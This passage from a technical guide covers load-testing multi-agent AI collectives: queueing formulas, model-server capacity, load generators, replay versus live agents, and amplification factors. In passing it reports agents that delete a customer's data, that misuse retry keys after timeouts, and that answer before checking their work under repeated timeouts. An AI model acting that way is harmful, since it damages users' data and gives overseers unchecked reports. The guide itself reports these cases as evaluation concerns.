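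The objection holds if goodput is reported alone. A task in which an agent deletes a customer's data adds zero to goodput, the same as a task that an agent sensibly halts. The evaluator should therefore report harm and goodput as separate scores. Run A then has a goodput of 36 tasks per hour and 2 harmful tasks per 100 accepted. Reporting only harm would be just as misleading, because runs can be harmless but unfinished, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

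The other part of the reply is to distinguish a safe stop from a stall. In a safe stop, something halts the task deliberately, records the reason, tells someone who can act on it, and leaves no locks held or changes half made. The deadlock in the export example is a stall. If the tester had instead ended its session and asked a person its question, the task would have stopped safely. The task misses the deadline either way, but after a safe stop it can resume as soon as the person answers.

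Stops still take up a reviewer's time. If the collective stops one task in ten, the reviewer gets six stops an hour, which fill the whole hour at ten minutes each. If there are more, the queue of unanswered questions grows. The reviewer may also become less careful. In Radpour's example, when a tired person spots only half of the hazards, the share that both miss rises from 6% to 15%.

Counting safe stops separately doesn't show whether each one was necessary. The evaluator could rerun the same task in an isolated copy with the stop disabled and see whether damage follows, but agents vary from run to run, and some damage takes longer to appear than any test lasts. Stopping may also do more damage than carrying on with a minor error, for example if the collective is halfway through moving a hospital's records. The two figures also don't settle how many extra repairs would justify one more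 harmful task. The people who run the collective and those it could hurt should decide that.

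## Calculating how much load the system can carry

An evaluator can use a few averages to estimate how much work a collective can carry before its backlog starts to grow. Evaluators need this estimate for load tests, because a test at 70% of capacity measures different things from one at 110%.

### When the backlog stays bounded

Suppose bug reports arrive at 1.75 per minute, so that 70 calls per minute reach a server that completes 60. The backlog grows by ten calls a minute. After an hour, 600 calls are waiting, and a new call has to wait ten minutes. Reordering the queue doesn't help, because the server is already busy all the time. At the normal utilisation of 0.67, the server can use the spare third of its time to clear a temporary backlog.

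Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a university lecture, proves the general rule by following the waits of successive calls. If a server handles one call at a time in order of arrival, each call waits as long as the previous one did, plus the previous call's processing time, minus the gap between the two arrivals. If the result is negative, the call doesn't wait at all:

$$W_{n+1} = \max(0,\; W_n + S_n - T_n),$$

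where $W_n$ is the wait of call $n$, $S_n$ its processing time and $T_n$ the gap before the next arrival. In the running example the average processing time is 1 second and the average gap 1.5 seconds, so while there is a queue, waits shrink by half a second per call on average. A run of long calls can push them up for a while. If the average gap is shorter than the average processing time, waits grow without limit.

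At a utilisation of exactly 1, calls arrive on average as fast as the server can handle them, but random fluctuations still make the queue grow, though more slowly than at a utilisation above 1. Jain (2012) notes that a server can run at exactly 1 without a queue if calls arrive at perfectly regular intervals and all take the same time, but agents don't send calls this way.

Jain also notes that a system with a limited number of customers, or limited room to wait, is always stable. This can mislead an evaluator. If the company allows 20 sessions at once, each with at most one open call, the server will never hold more than 20 calls. But at 1.75 reports per minute, the number of reports that no agent has started still grows. The evaluator should therefore count the backlog from the point where tasks enter the system.

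### From backlog to delay

Little's law connects the number of calls in a system to the time they spend there:

$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the average number of calls waiting or in progress, $\lambda$ the arrival rate and $W$ the average time from arrival to completion. The proof in Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, takes three lines. Suppose $N$ calls arrive during a period of length $T$ and spend a total time $A$ in the system. Then $L = A/T$, $\lambda = N/T$ and $W = A/N$, so $L$ equals $\lambda W$. It works because a call that is in the system to be counted is also accumulating time.

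The law holds exactly for any measured period that starts and ends with an empty system, regardless of the order of service or how much the arrival rate varies. If some calls are open at the start or the end, it still holds as long as the averages include those calls and count only their time within the period.

This makes the law a good check on logs. If 40 calls arrive per minute and each takes 3 seconds, 2 calls should be open on average. If the server reports an average of 10, the true average time is 15 seconds, and a log that shows 3 seconds probably leaves out calls that never finished. The law also applies to tasks. If one bug report arrives per minute and each repair takes 12 minutes, 12 reports are open on average.

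Little's law also holds under severe overload. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded a model server whose clients gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds. In runs where the server dropped attempts once clients gave up on them, the average queue was within 2% of the arrival rate of attempts multiplied by 120 seconds.

To predict a delay before measuring it, one needs assumptions about how calls arrive and how long they take. In the simplest model, calls arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, and processing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. A new call then finds $L$ calls ahead of it on average. If the server completes $\mu$ calls per minute, each takes $1/\mu$ minutes on average, and so does the new call, which gives $W = (L+1)/\mu$. Replacing $L$ with $\lambda W$ and solving for $W$,

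$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

At 40 calls per minute, the average time is 1/(60 − 40) of a minute, or 3 seconds. At 56, it is 1/(60 − 56) of a minute, or 15 seconds. So 40% more traffic makes the average call take five times as long, even though the server is still below capacity. At 60, the denominator is zero and there is no steady state.

The slowest calls matter more than the average if agents use timeouts. In this model the times are also exponentially distributed, so with a 30-second timeout, about one call in 22,000 would time out at 40 calls per minute, but about one in seven would at 56. Each timeout may lead to a retry that adds to the load.

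### Bursts and uneven calls

Two collectives with the same utilisation can have very different delays. Kingman's approximation adds the effect of variability:

$$\text{mean wait} \approx \frac{1}{\mu} \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is utilisation, and the wait excludes the call's own processing time. The coefficient $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for processing times. Both equal 1 in the simple model above. According to Technion's lecture, the formula is exact when arrivals are random in the sense used above, and otherwise becomes more accurate as utilisation approaches 1.

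Suppose that 90% of calls take half a second and the rest take 5.5 seconds. The mean is still 1 second, but $c_s^2$ is 2.25. With random arrivals at 56 calls per minute, the mean wait is 14 × (1 + 2.25)/2, or about 23 seconds. If every call took exactly 1 second, the mean wait would be 7 seconds. The long calls raise the mean because the short ones behind them have to wait. Agents produce this kind of mixture whenever some prompts are in the cache and others aren't.

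Bursts have a similar effect through $c_a$. A planner that starts several workers at once sends a burst of calls, and a faulty software release causes a burst of tasks. The table compares the simple model with a bursty workload in which both coefficients are 2. It also shows how long the export task would spend on its 28 consecutive calls, excluding tool time.

| Calls per minute | Utilisation | Time per call, simple | Time per call, bursty | Export task, simple | Export task, bursty |
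|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 3 s | 9 s | 1.4 min | 4.2 min |
| 50 | 0.83 | 6 s | 21 s | 2.8 min | 9.8 min |
| 56 | 0.93 | 15 s | 57 s | 7 min | 27 min |
| 59 | 0.98 | 60 s | 237 s | 28 min | 111 min |

With a 20-minute deadline, the collective can handle 56 calls per minute if traffic is smooth but not if it is bursty. The average export task takes the full 20 minutes at about 58.6 calls per minute in the simple model and at about 55 in the bursty one. A collective's useful capacity is therefore somewhat below the load at which it becomes unstable, by an amount that depends on the workload.

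These figures don't apply exactly to a real model server, because it processes many calls at once. A server with a total capacity of one call per second can take several seconds to finish a single call, even when it has no other work. Delay on a real server still rises steeply near capacity.

### Model servers and agent routes

A more realistic model has to include how a server combines calls. The server works in rounds, each processing tokens from many calls up to a fixed limit called the token budget. In one round, it can process hundreds of a call's prompt tokens but only one of the call's answer tokens, because each answer token depends on the one before.

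Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, prove that such a server is stable if

$$\lambda\,(m_p + m_d) < \frac{b}{t_b},$$

where $m_p$ and $m_d$ are the average numbers of prompt and answer tokens per call, $b$ is the token budget and $t_b$ is the time a full round takes. The left side is the rate at which tokens arrive, and the right side is the fastest rate at which the server can process them. Above this limit the backlog grows under any scheduler (the program that chooses the tokens for each round).

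For the model CodeLlama-34B on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), Dai and colleagues fitted the time per round as 11.28 milliseconds plus 35.47 milliseconds for every block of 128 tokens. With a budget of 1,024 tokens per round, a full round takes 295 milliseconds, so the server can process about 3,470 tokens per second. If calls average 129 prompt tokens and 112 answer tokens, it can handle about 14.4 calls per second.

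The guarantee of stability below the limit requires a work-conserving scheduler, which fills the token budget whenever enough tokens are ready. The proof also assumes that newer calls can't keep overtaking an older one indefinitely. Some older software isn't work-conserving because it never mixes prompt and answer tokens in the same round. In an experiment with calls of the lengths just given arriving at 14 per second, queues kept growing under two such systems, FasterTransformer and the original vLLM. Recent versions of vLLM can mix prompt and answer tokens, and are work-conserving when they do.

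The guarantee also holds when one server handles several kinds of call, even if finishing one call triggers another. The evaluator only has to count the extra calls. For example, if a reviewing agent sends a fifth of all repairs back to the coder, the coder handles 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 repairs per task.

It also extends to several servers, as long as work never returns to a server it has left and each server's load is below its capacity. The first server clears its initial backlog and from then on passes work along at the rate it arrives. The next server then receives a steady flow it can handle, and so on down the route.

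Tasks that split and rejoin are harder to analyse because a finished piece may have to wait for the others. Dai and colleagues show that if every server works roughly in order of arrival, no piece of a task gets far ahead of the others, so the number of half-finished tasks waiting to rejoin stays bounded. The task is then stable if each server it uses is below capacity. This guarantees only that the backlog stays bounded, and each task must still wait for its slowest piece.

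The guarantee fails when routes between servers form a loop. Dai and colleagues simulate a shop with two servers. A product search needs a short step on server 1 and then a long one on server 2, while a customer complaint needs a short step on server 2 and then a long one on server 1. When both servers give priority to long steps, the backlog grows without limit even though each server is loaded to only 90% of its capacity.

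While server 1 works on long complaint steps, new searches wait there for their short step, so server 2 runs out of long search steps. Meanwhile, server 2 quickly finishes the short steps of new complaints and sends the complaints to server 1, keeping it busy. When server 1 catches up, it sends the accumulated searches to server 2, which gives them priority. New complaints then wait at server 2, and server 1 runs out of long steps. The backlog grows with each cycle. Long steps make up 544 of every 608 tokens of work, so at this load they need about 80% of each server's time. That is possible only if both servers do long steps at the same time, but the priorities make them take turns.

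Reversing the priorities restored stability in the simulation, so a loop doesn't always cause instability. In the running example, the planner, coder and tester share one server, so passing work between them creates no loop between servers. If the company moved the planner to its own server, work would go from the planner's server to the workers' server and back. Keeping both servers below capacity would no longer guarantee a bounded backlog, and the company would have to test the arrangement or choose its priorities carefully.

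Even on one server, the guarantee can fail if the operator limits the number of calls per round, usually to save memory. With a limit of 100 calls and a deliberately difficult workload, the work-conserving scheduler Sarathi-Serve was stable with a budget of 128 tokens but not with 1,024. With the larger budget, the server processed prompts quickly until 100 calls were all generating answers. It then had no room for other work and processed only 100 tokens per round. A capacity figure therefore applies only to the scheduler settings used to measure or calculate it.

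### Limits set by cache memory

A server also has to hold in memory the intermediate results for every token of every call in progress. With long prompts, it can run out of memory before processing speed becomes the limit. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) derives a capacity for this case.

A call takes up more memory as it proceeds. The server first processes the prompt in chunks of $\hat{s}$ tokens and then adds one answer token per round. For a prompt of $s$ tokens and an answer of $o$ tokens, the total over all rounds is

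$$g(s,o) = \frac{(1 + s/\hat{s})\,s + 2os + (1+o)\,o}{2}.$$

The unit is one token held for one round. If the memory holds $M$ tokens and a round lasts $\bar{b}$ seconds on average, the server can complete at most

$$\mu = \frac{M}{\bar{b}\;\mathbb{E}[g(s,o)]}$$

calls per second, where $\mathbb{E}[g(s,o)]$ is the average of $g$ over all calls. Above this rate the backlog grows under any scheduler. The server is stable below $\mu(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the largest possible call divided by $M$. The small margin is needed because the server can't always fill the last bit of memory.

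For example, suppose a call has a 1,000-token prompt, processed in two chunks of 500, and a 100-token answer. The prompt uses 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 units and the answer uses 1,001 + 1,002 + … + 1,100 = 105,050, for a total of 106,550. With memory for 100,000 tokens and rounds of 0.04 seconds, capacity is about 23 calls per second. Doubling the length of either the prompt or the answer roughly halves capacity, and doubling both cuts it to about a quarter.

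Because the prompt and answer lengths are multiplied, calculating $g$ from their averages can give a misleading result. If half of the calls have prompts and answers twice as long as in this example and the other half are very short, the average lengths barely change, but capacity falls to about 12 calls per second. An evaluator should calculate $g$ for each recorded call and then average the results.

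Nie and colleagues tested the formula with Llama-3-8B on an A100 with memory for 131,000 tokens. In one workload, it predicted 3.26 calls per second and the GPU completed 3.39. Queues stayed short at 1 and 3 arrivals per second and grew steadily at 5. The error was below 10% in every workload, including a set of long documents and a test with eight GPUs. The formula sometimes overestimated capacity. When prompts averaged twice the length of answers, it predicted 3.96 calls per second and the GPU completed 3.65. To calculate how many GPUs are needed if each runs at 90% of capacity, a planner would divide the expected arrival rate by 0.9 times $\mu$. At 20 calls per second, the first workload would need seven GPUs.

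Agents' prompts are much longer. The median call in the Terminal-Bench recordings described earlier had 25,600 prompt tokens and 160 answer tokens. If every call were like that, with chunks of 512 tokens and rounds of 0.04 seconds, the same GPU could complete at most about 41 calls per minute, since only five calls fit into memory at once. Because a single call takes up a fifth of the memory, the formula guarantees stability only up to about 33 calls per minute, and it doesn't determine whether the system is stable between 33 and 41.

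Prompt caching saves processing time by reusing earlier results, but those results still occupy memory while the server generates the answer. Even skipping prompt processing entirely would reduce $g$ by only about 14%. The formula also treats a call's memory as free once the call ends, but a server has to keep the results to reuse them in the session's next call.

### Measuring capacity

Calculations like these are useful for planning, but the evaluator should also measure capacity directly. Zhang and Wang did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one H100 GPU, with prompts of about 12,000 tokens and answers of about 400. They switched retries off and sent calls in stages of 300 seconds, each at 1.5 times the rate of the previous one, until the queue grew by at least 0.1 calls per second. In the last stage 3.388 calls arrived per second and the queue grew by 0.605. The server must have handled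 the rest:

$$3.388 - 0.605 \approx 2.78 \text{ calls per second}.$$

The stages alone would have given only a rough range, because the previous stage ran at about 2.26 calls per second. Subtracting the growth of the queue gives a much more precise figure without having to search for the exact point where the queue begins to grow.

The same method works for whole tasks. If the evaluator sends the bug-fixing collective 2 reports per minute and the number of open reports grows by 0.5 per minute, the collective can handle 1.5 reports, or 60 calls, per minute. Retries should be off, as they were for Zhang and Wang, because otherwise the queue contains several copies of the same call. The evaluator should also discard data from the beginning of the overloaded stage, when the number of open reports rises partly because agents are still filling up with work. The result is the rate at which the collective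 closes reports, including those with wrong or late repairs, so goodput at that load may be much lower.

Each capacity figure holds only for one workload and configuration. Zhang and Wang measured capacity separately for each model, and measured it again when they gave half of the calls 3,000-token prompts. The larger Qwen3-14B handled 1.09 calls per second on the original workload.

### Where agents break the assumptions

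The formulas treat capacity as fixed, but it depends on the cache and can fall under the load that a test creates. A short calibration that starts with plenty of free memory may therefore overestimate capacity during sustained heavy use. Zhang and Wang's workload would not show this clearly because its calls were independent and shared only their first 2,000 tokens, whereas an agent's call repeats nearly all of the previous one. For a collective, the evaluator should replay whole sessions and wait until the cache is full before measuring.

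Dai and colleagues also assume that the number of calls arriving in one moment is independent of the number arriving in the next. Agents' calls are not independent, because one bug report leads to 40 calls and one faulty release leads to many reports. This is unlikely to change the stability limit for a single server much, since that limit depends on long-run averages, but it can make waits much longer than the formulas predict. Slow replies also delay some calls, because each session waits for one answer before sending the next call.

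The most important assumption is that the amount of work per task doesn't depend on delay. But slow replies lead to retries, and a planner that gives up on a slow worker may start another. In Zhang and Wang's setup, calls arriving at 0.6 times capacity become 2.4 times capacity if each one is sent four times. At a constant one report per minute, the bug-fixing collective could therefore have a utilisation of 0.67 while replies are fast and 1.33 once the server is so slow that agents send every call twice.

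## Generating a realistic test load

To test a collective under load, an evaluator needs a load generator, a program that sends the collective work in place of real users. The main design choice is whether the generator keeps sending work when the collective slows down.

### Open, closed and partly open load

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of load. In an open load, requests arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on the state of the system. In a closed load, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the answer, pause and send the next one. In a partly open load, new sessions arrive as in an open load, but each request within a session waits for the previous answer.

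Agent sessions are usually partly open, as Lu and colleagues point out, because new tasks keep arriving while each agent waits for the answer to its last request. But a fixed team of agents working through one large project, such as a long proof, is closer to a closed load.

A closed load eases off just when the system gets into trouble. Suppose 12 simulated agents each wait 3 seconds for an answer and then spend 15 seconds running a tool. Together they send

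$$\frac{12 \text{ agents}}{3 \text{ s} + 15 \text{ s}} = 0.67 \text{ calls per second},$$

or 40 calls per minute, the normal load in the running example. If answers slow to 45 seconds, the same 12 agents send only 12 calls per minute. In the real collective, one bug report would still arrive every minute. A repair with 40 such calls in a row would take 40 minutes, so by Little's law the number of open reports would climb from 12 towards 40, and the server would get no relief.

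Schroeder and colleagues compared open and closed loads on real systems, including a web server tested with replayed traffic from the 1998 football World Cup site. At the same utilisation, average response times were orders of magnitude lower under a closed load of 50 users than under an open load. A closed load cannot have more requests in the queue than users. Adding users narrows the gap in response times only slowly. When some requests were much longer than others, even a closed load of 1,000 users gave much shorter response times than an open load.

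Their rule of thumb is that a partly open load behaves like an open one if sessions average 5 requests or fewer, and like a closed one if they average about 10 or more. At 40 calls per task, the bug-fixing collective's load would count as closed. But the rule comes from comparing response times at loads the system could sustain. In an overload, a closed generator can't reproduce the pile-up of sessions, so the evaluator still needs a partly open one.

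They also found that the pause between requests hardly affected response times in a partly open system, because the server had the same work to do either way. This doesn't carry over to agents. For them, the pause is the time a tool takes, and a long one can make the session lose its cached results, which adds work. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, longer tool times made the cache more likely to run out before any other resource. The generator should therefore use realistic tool times.

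Ready-made tools often produce the wrong kind of load for agents. *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) reports that most load generators for language models send independent requests at a set rate. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) reports that many have switched to a fixed number of simultaneous requests, which hides the delays that unrestricted traffic would cause. *ServerBench* (2026) replays whole coding sessions with their subagents but limits the number of active top-level sessions. This is a reasonable way to compare servers, but it can't reveal a growing backlog of sessions.

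A partly open generator is simple to build. Schroeder and colleagues gave theirs a file that listed each session's start time and requests, one session per line. The generator started every session on time and scheduled each later request only when the previous one had finished. For a collective, the file also has to record which agents wait for which, as the planner in the export task waits for the coder and the tester. Lu and colleagues replayed independent sessions, so their load left out this kind of waiting.

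### Coordinated omission

A generator that is supposed to send requests on a schedule can also give misleading results if it stops sending them while the system is stuck. Gil Tene, an engineer and co-founder of the software company Azul Systems, calls this error coordinated omission.

Suppose a test plan calls for one request per second for 200 seconds. The system answers in 10 milliseconds for the first 100 seconds, then freezes for the last 100. A client that waits for each answer before sending the next request records 100 fast answers and one that took 100 seconds. The average response time is 1 second, and the 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of answers arrived) is 10 milliseconds.

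The plan had 100 requests in the frozen period, but the client left out the results of 99 of them. The first request would have waited 100 seconds, the next 99, and so on down to 1, for an average of about 50 seconds. Over all 200 planned requests, the average delay is about 25 seconds and the 99th percentile is 98 seconds.

Sending requests faster makes the error worse. Tene's *How NOT to Measure Latency* gives a similar example with 100 requests per second. The true average is again about 25 seconds, but the client now averages the one slow answer with 10,000 fast ones and reports about 11 milliseconds.

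*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) credits Tene with the remedy, which is to time each request from when the client should have sent it. With agents, this applies only to the start of each session, because later calls have no planned time and a real agent would also wait for its answers. The evaluator should start every session on schedule, even if all the earlier ones are stuck, and measure each task from its planned arrival.

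Tene suggests checking a client by freezing the system on purpose and seeing whether the reported delays match the freeze. Another useful check is to run the client against a dummy server that answers immediately, because an overloaded client can make a healthy system look slow. Chandrasekar and Kramberger did this with several popular tools. When they asked for 1,000 requests per second, one tool sent 146 and another 443, and tools that fell short like this reported delays of up to 58 seconds, all caused by the client. Few collectives need 1,000 requests per second, but on a small cloud machine one client sent only 39 of the 100 requested. Live agents need far more memory and processor time than a simple client, so the evaluator should log each session's scheduled and actual start times.

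### Load shapes

How the load changes over time determines which problems a test can find. The rates in the table are for the bug-fixing collective, which can handle 1.5 reports per minute.

| Load shape | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Slow ramp | From 0.5 to 1.8 reports per minute over 8 hours | The load at which delays rise and goodput stops growing |
| Step | From 1 to 1.4 reports per minute, held for 2 hours | Whether the backlog settles at a new level |
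| Surge | From 1 to 2 reports per minute for 10 minutes, then back to 1 | Whether the system recovers |
| Long steady run | 1 report per minute for 2 days | Problems that build up slowly, such as locks that agents never release |

A ramp has to be slow relative to how long the tasks take. In the example, the load rises by only about 0.03 reports per minute during a 12-minute repair, so each measurement is taken at a nearly constant load. A faster ramp could pass the limit well before the backlog became visible. The evaluator can instead run each load level separately. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight levels, restarting the server each time. Restarting stops one level from affecting the next, but each run then needs time to fill the cache.

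A step also takes time to have its full effect, because each new report spreads its 40 calls over about 12 minutes. Zhang and Wang measured capacity in five-minute stages, which suited their independent calls but would be too short here.

After a surge, the evaluator has to watch for long enough that a healthy system could have recovered. If a surge of length $D$ raises utilisation to $\rho_s$, and utilisation then returns to $\rho_b$, clearing the backlog takes at least

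$$D \times \frac{\rho_s - 1}{1 - \rho_b}.$$

Zhang and Wang sent calls at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds and then at 0.6 times capacity. The formula gives 455 seconds to clear the backlog, and they watched for 720 seconds. In the table's example, a ten-minute surge raises utilisation from 2/3 to 4/3, so the backlog takes at least another ten minutes to clear. The last reports to arrive also need 12 minutes for their own repairs. If the evaluator stopped after five minutes, even a healthy collective would seem stuck.

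Long steady runs are a poor way to find faults that don't build up over time. Gretz and colleagues recorded which statements in a model server's code ran during each test. When they extended one replay from 20 minutes to an hour, it reached 33 new statements but missed 32 that the shorter run had reached. For faults that don't build up, they recommend spending the time on more varied workloads instead.

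### Setting the size of a surge

An evaluator can measure the size of an ordinary surge from production data by counting the sessions that started in each ten-minute window and comparing the busiest window with the hourly average. The evaluator should count new sessions rather than calls, because retries and delegated work can inflate the number of calls.

Lu and colleagues did this with two traces from Bailian, a model platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. They thinned the traces to the traffic of a single deployment. In the thinned traces, traffic in the busiest ten-minute windows exceeded the hourly mean by 16–49%. If the bug-fixing collective's traffic rose by 49%, its server would receive 59.6 calls per minute, just below its capacity of 60.

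These percentages don't transfer to a smaller system, where chance alone produces larger swings. The bug-fixing collective averages ten reports per ten-minute window. If they arrive independently, the busiest of the six windows in an hour will have about 14, or 40% more than average, without any real change in demand. Shorter windows would have larger peaks relative to their average. An evaluator should therefore use the system's own arrivals if possible, and otherwise randomly remove arrivals from a larger trace until it has the same rate.

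A few days of data also won't include rare events, such as the faulty release that brought ten reports in one minute. A sensible test starts with the ordinary peak and then applies larger surges until the system stops recovering. Lu and colleagues tried load increases from 25% to 300%, and the smallest increase that did lasting damage depended on how busy the system already was.

### Recorded sessions or live agents

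The evaluator can fill this schedule with live agents, which do real tasks, or with recorded sessions, which a program replays without any agent making decisions. Instead of running each tool, a replay usually waits for as long as the tool took in the recording, as in MAServeBench, while the model server still processes the prompts and generates answers. Skipping the tools saves resources and prevents the replay from deleting anyone's files.

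Recordings are also far more repeatable than live agents. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two programming tasks 50 times each with live agents, with the model's randomness set to zero. The total time for the model and tools still varied, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean for the first task and 115% for the second. In the second task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops. In replay, the standard deviations were 0.7% and 1.3%. To get the standard error down to 5% of the mean, an evaluator would need about 27 live runs of the first task and 530 of the second, but only one replay of either.

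The size of the same task also varies between runs. Gretz and colleagues recorded 40 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran them again. The median live rerun used about as many input tokens as its recording, but at the 95th percentile, live reruns used up to 4.98 times as many. Replays stayed within 1.18 times the recorded number.

A recording has to keep the text, or at least which parts of it repeat, because caching depends on repeated text. Gretz and colleagues found a fault that appeared only when sessions began with the same long text, as those from Terminal-Bench do. The program that distributed calls tended to send them to servers that had already cached that text, so a few servers got most of the work while others were almost idle. Public recordings in which different sessions shared no text did not expose the fault. Public recordings also led to overestimates of capacity. With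 sessions recorded on the models being deployed, the servers reached only about half the concurrency and 60% of the throughput they had reached with public recordings.

To create a heavy load from a few recordings, the generator has to run several copies of each. Unless the copies differ, the server will find most of their text in its cache and seem faster than it is. Gretz and colleagues added a different marker to each copy to prevent this. The marker should come after any instructions that real sessions share, so that the server can still reuse them.

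The main weakness of recordings is that the agents' decisions are fixed, so a recorded planner can't respond to a slow worker by starting a second one. Tool delays are fixed too, which can matter a lot. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* that tools took 13% to 48% of the total time in live runs. A replay also can't measure goodput, since it doesn't produce new repairs to check.

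Some evidence suggests that live agents respond to delays in ways that are hard to predict. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a tool call that had timed out and a key that would let them repeat it without doing the action twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the tool's description called an additional key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it called that key an "Alternative key string". Two other models always chose correctly. *ChromaFlow* (2026) suggests that repeated timeouts can also push an agent to answer before it has checked its work. Neither study put a collective under heavy load, so how much agents change their behaviour in an overload is still unknown, and an evaluator has to test it on the system at hand.

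### Combining recordings and live agents

Gretz and colleagues recommend recording live agents, replaying the recordings at increasing load, and testing live agents again before release. For the bug-fixing collective, the evaluator could start by recording 200 repairs at the normal load, including the text of every call, how long each tool took and which agents waited for which. Replaying them at the same load should give about the same delays and the same share of text read from the cache. If it doesn't, the evaluator should fix the replay before using it for anything else.

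The evaluator can then replay the recordings with all four load shapes and look for the loads at which delays or the backlog change sharply. The evaluator needs live agents at only a few loads, such as the normal load, a load just below the limit and one surge. Each live run should use the same tasks and arrival times as the replay, and the evaluator should repeat it several times because live agents vary so much.

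Comparing the two shows how the agents respond to delay. Suppose live agents make 40 calls per task at the normal load, as in the recordings, but 48 when answers are slow. The server can still complete 60 calls per minute, which is now enough for only 1.25 reports per minute instead of 1.5. The replay would have overestimated capacity by a fifth. The evaluator can also record the slow live runs and replay them later at similar delays.

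If many live runs would cost too much, the evaluator can run a few live agents alongside replayed sessions that supply most of the load. The live agents then face realistic delays, and the evaluator can check their repairs. But any extra calls they make are too few to slow the server much further, so this cheaper test can miss an overload that a full set of live agents would cause.

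## Measuring amplification

An amplification factor is the amount of work, errors or messages that a system produces, divided by a stated baseline. For example, if live agents make 48 calls per task when answers are slow and 40 otherwise, their amplification factor is 1.2. The term covers at least five different ratios, and two of them can differ more than tenfold for the same system.

| Ratio | Formula | Records needed |
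|---|---|---|
| Attempts per call | Attempts that reach the server ÷ calls | A call identifier on every attempt |
| Work per task | Calls or tokens per task ÷ the same figure for a named baseline | Calls and tokens by task, for both systems |
| Tasks per original task | All tasks ÷ tasks that came from outside | The parent of every task |
| Error amplification | Collective's error rate ÷ single agent's error rate | Checked results from both on the same tasks |
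| Reproduction number | Mean number of further agents that one affected agent affects | Who read what from whom, and what they did next |

Extra attempts, calls and tasks all add to the load. In the running example, ordinary work uses 40 of the 60 calls per minute that the server can handle, so the server saturates when load grows by a factor of 1.5, whatever the cause.

### Attempts per call

Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the software makes at most $k$ attempts. A second attempt happens with probability $p$, a third with probability $p^2$, and so on, so the mean number of attempts per call is

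$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1} = \frac{1-p^k}{1-p}.$$

With a limit of four attempts, this is 1.11 if a tenth of attempts fail and 1.88 if half do. It reaches 1.5 when about a third fail. If failed attempts use as much of the server's capacity as successful ones, a value of 1.5 is enough to saturate it.

Retries put much more load on a server when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the agent program tries a call four times. Each try goes to a gateway, a program that forwards calls to the server, which also makes four tries. The gateway sends each of these through a network library that tries four times as well. If every attempt fails, the server receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts for one call. The server in the running example would take more than a minute to process them all.

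This is hard to notice in normal operation because the outer layers retry only after the inner ones have used up their retries. When 10% of attempts fail, three layers average 1.11 attempts per call, the same as one layer. When 90% fail, three layers average 10 attempts and a single layer averages 3.4. Measuring the factor when few attempts fail therefore doesn't show how large it would be during an outage. It is safer to read the retry settings of every layer and multiply them, then make a test server reject every request for a few minutes and count the requests that arrive. The count has to come from the server because the agent program's log would show only four attempts.

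The formula also assumes that $p$ stays fixed, whereas in an overload the retries themselves raise it.

### Calls or tokens per task

The second source of extra load is the additional calls a collective needs for a task compared with some alternative. The increase depends on the alternative. Anthropic's multi-agent system, for example, uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat but only about 3.75 times as many as a single agent, because a single agent uses about 4 times as many as a chat.

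The choice of unit also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, three agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The current version covers 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Prompts and tools were the same throughout.

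A single agent averaged 7.2 turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) per task. Independent teams took 1.6 times as many, decentralised teams 3.6, centralised teams 3.8 and hybrid teams 6.2. But the researchers matched the total budget of reasoning tokens across the single agent and the teams, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Measured in those tokens, the ratio to a single agent would be about 1 for every team.

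An evaluator who cares about useful work should also count turns per successful task. Independent teams succeeded less often than a single agent (37.0% against 46.6%), so their amplification factor rises from 1.6 for turns per task to 2.0 for turns per successful task.

The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the turn counts predicts 157 turns per task for a team of ten. But their main experiments used at most four agents, and teams of three ranged from 11.4 to 26.1 turns depending on how they were organised. Measuring the actual collective is therefore more reliable than extrapolating from this curve.

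### Tasks that create further tasks

An agent that repairs one bug may notice another and file a new report, which becomes a task of its own. Suppose each task creates $m$ further tasks on average, all of equal cost. One original task then leads to $m$ tasks in the next generation, $m^2$ in the one after that, and so on. The expected total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{for } m < 1.$$

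If $m$ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. The server in the running example already saturates at $m = 1/3$, where $1/(1-m) = 1.5$ and each three bug reports that the agents handle lead to one new one.

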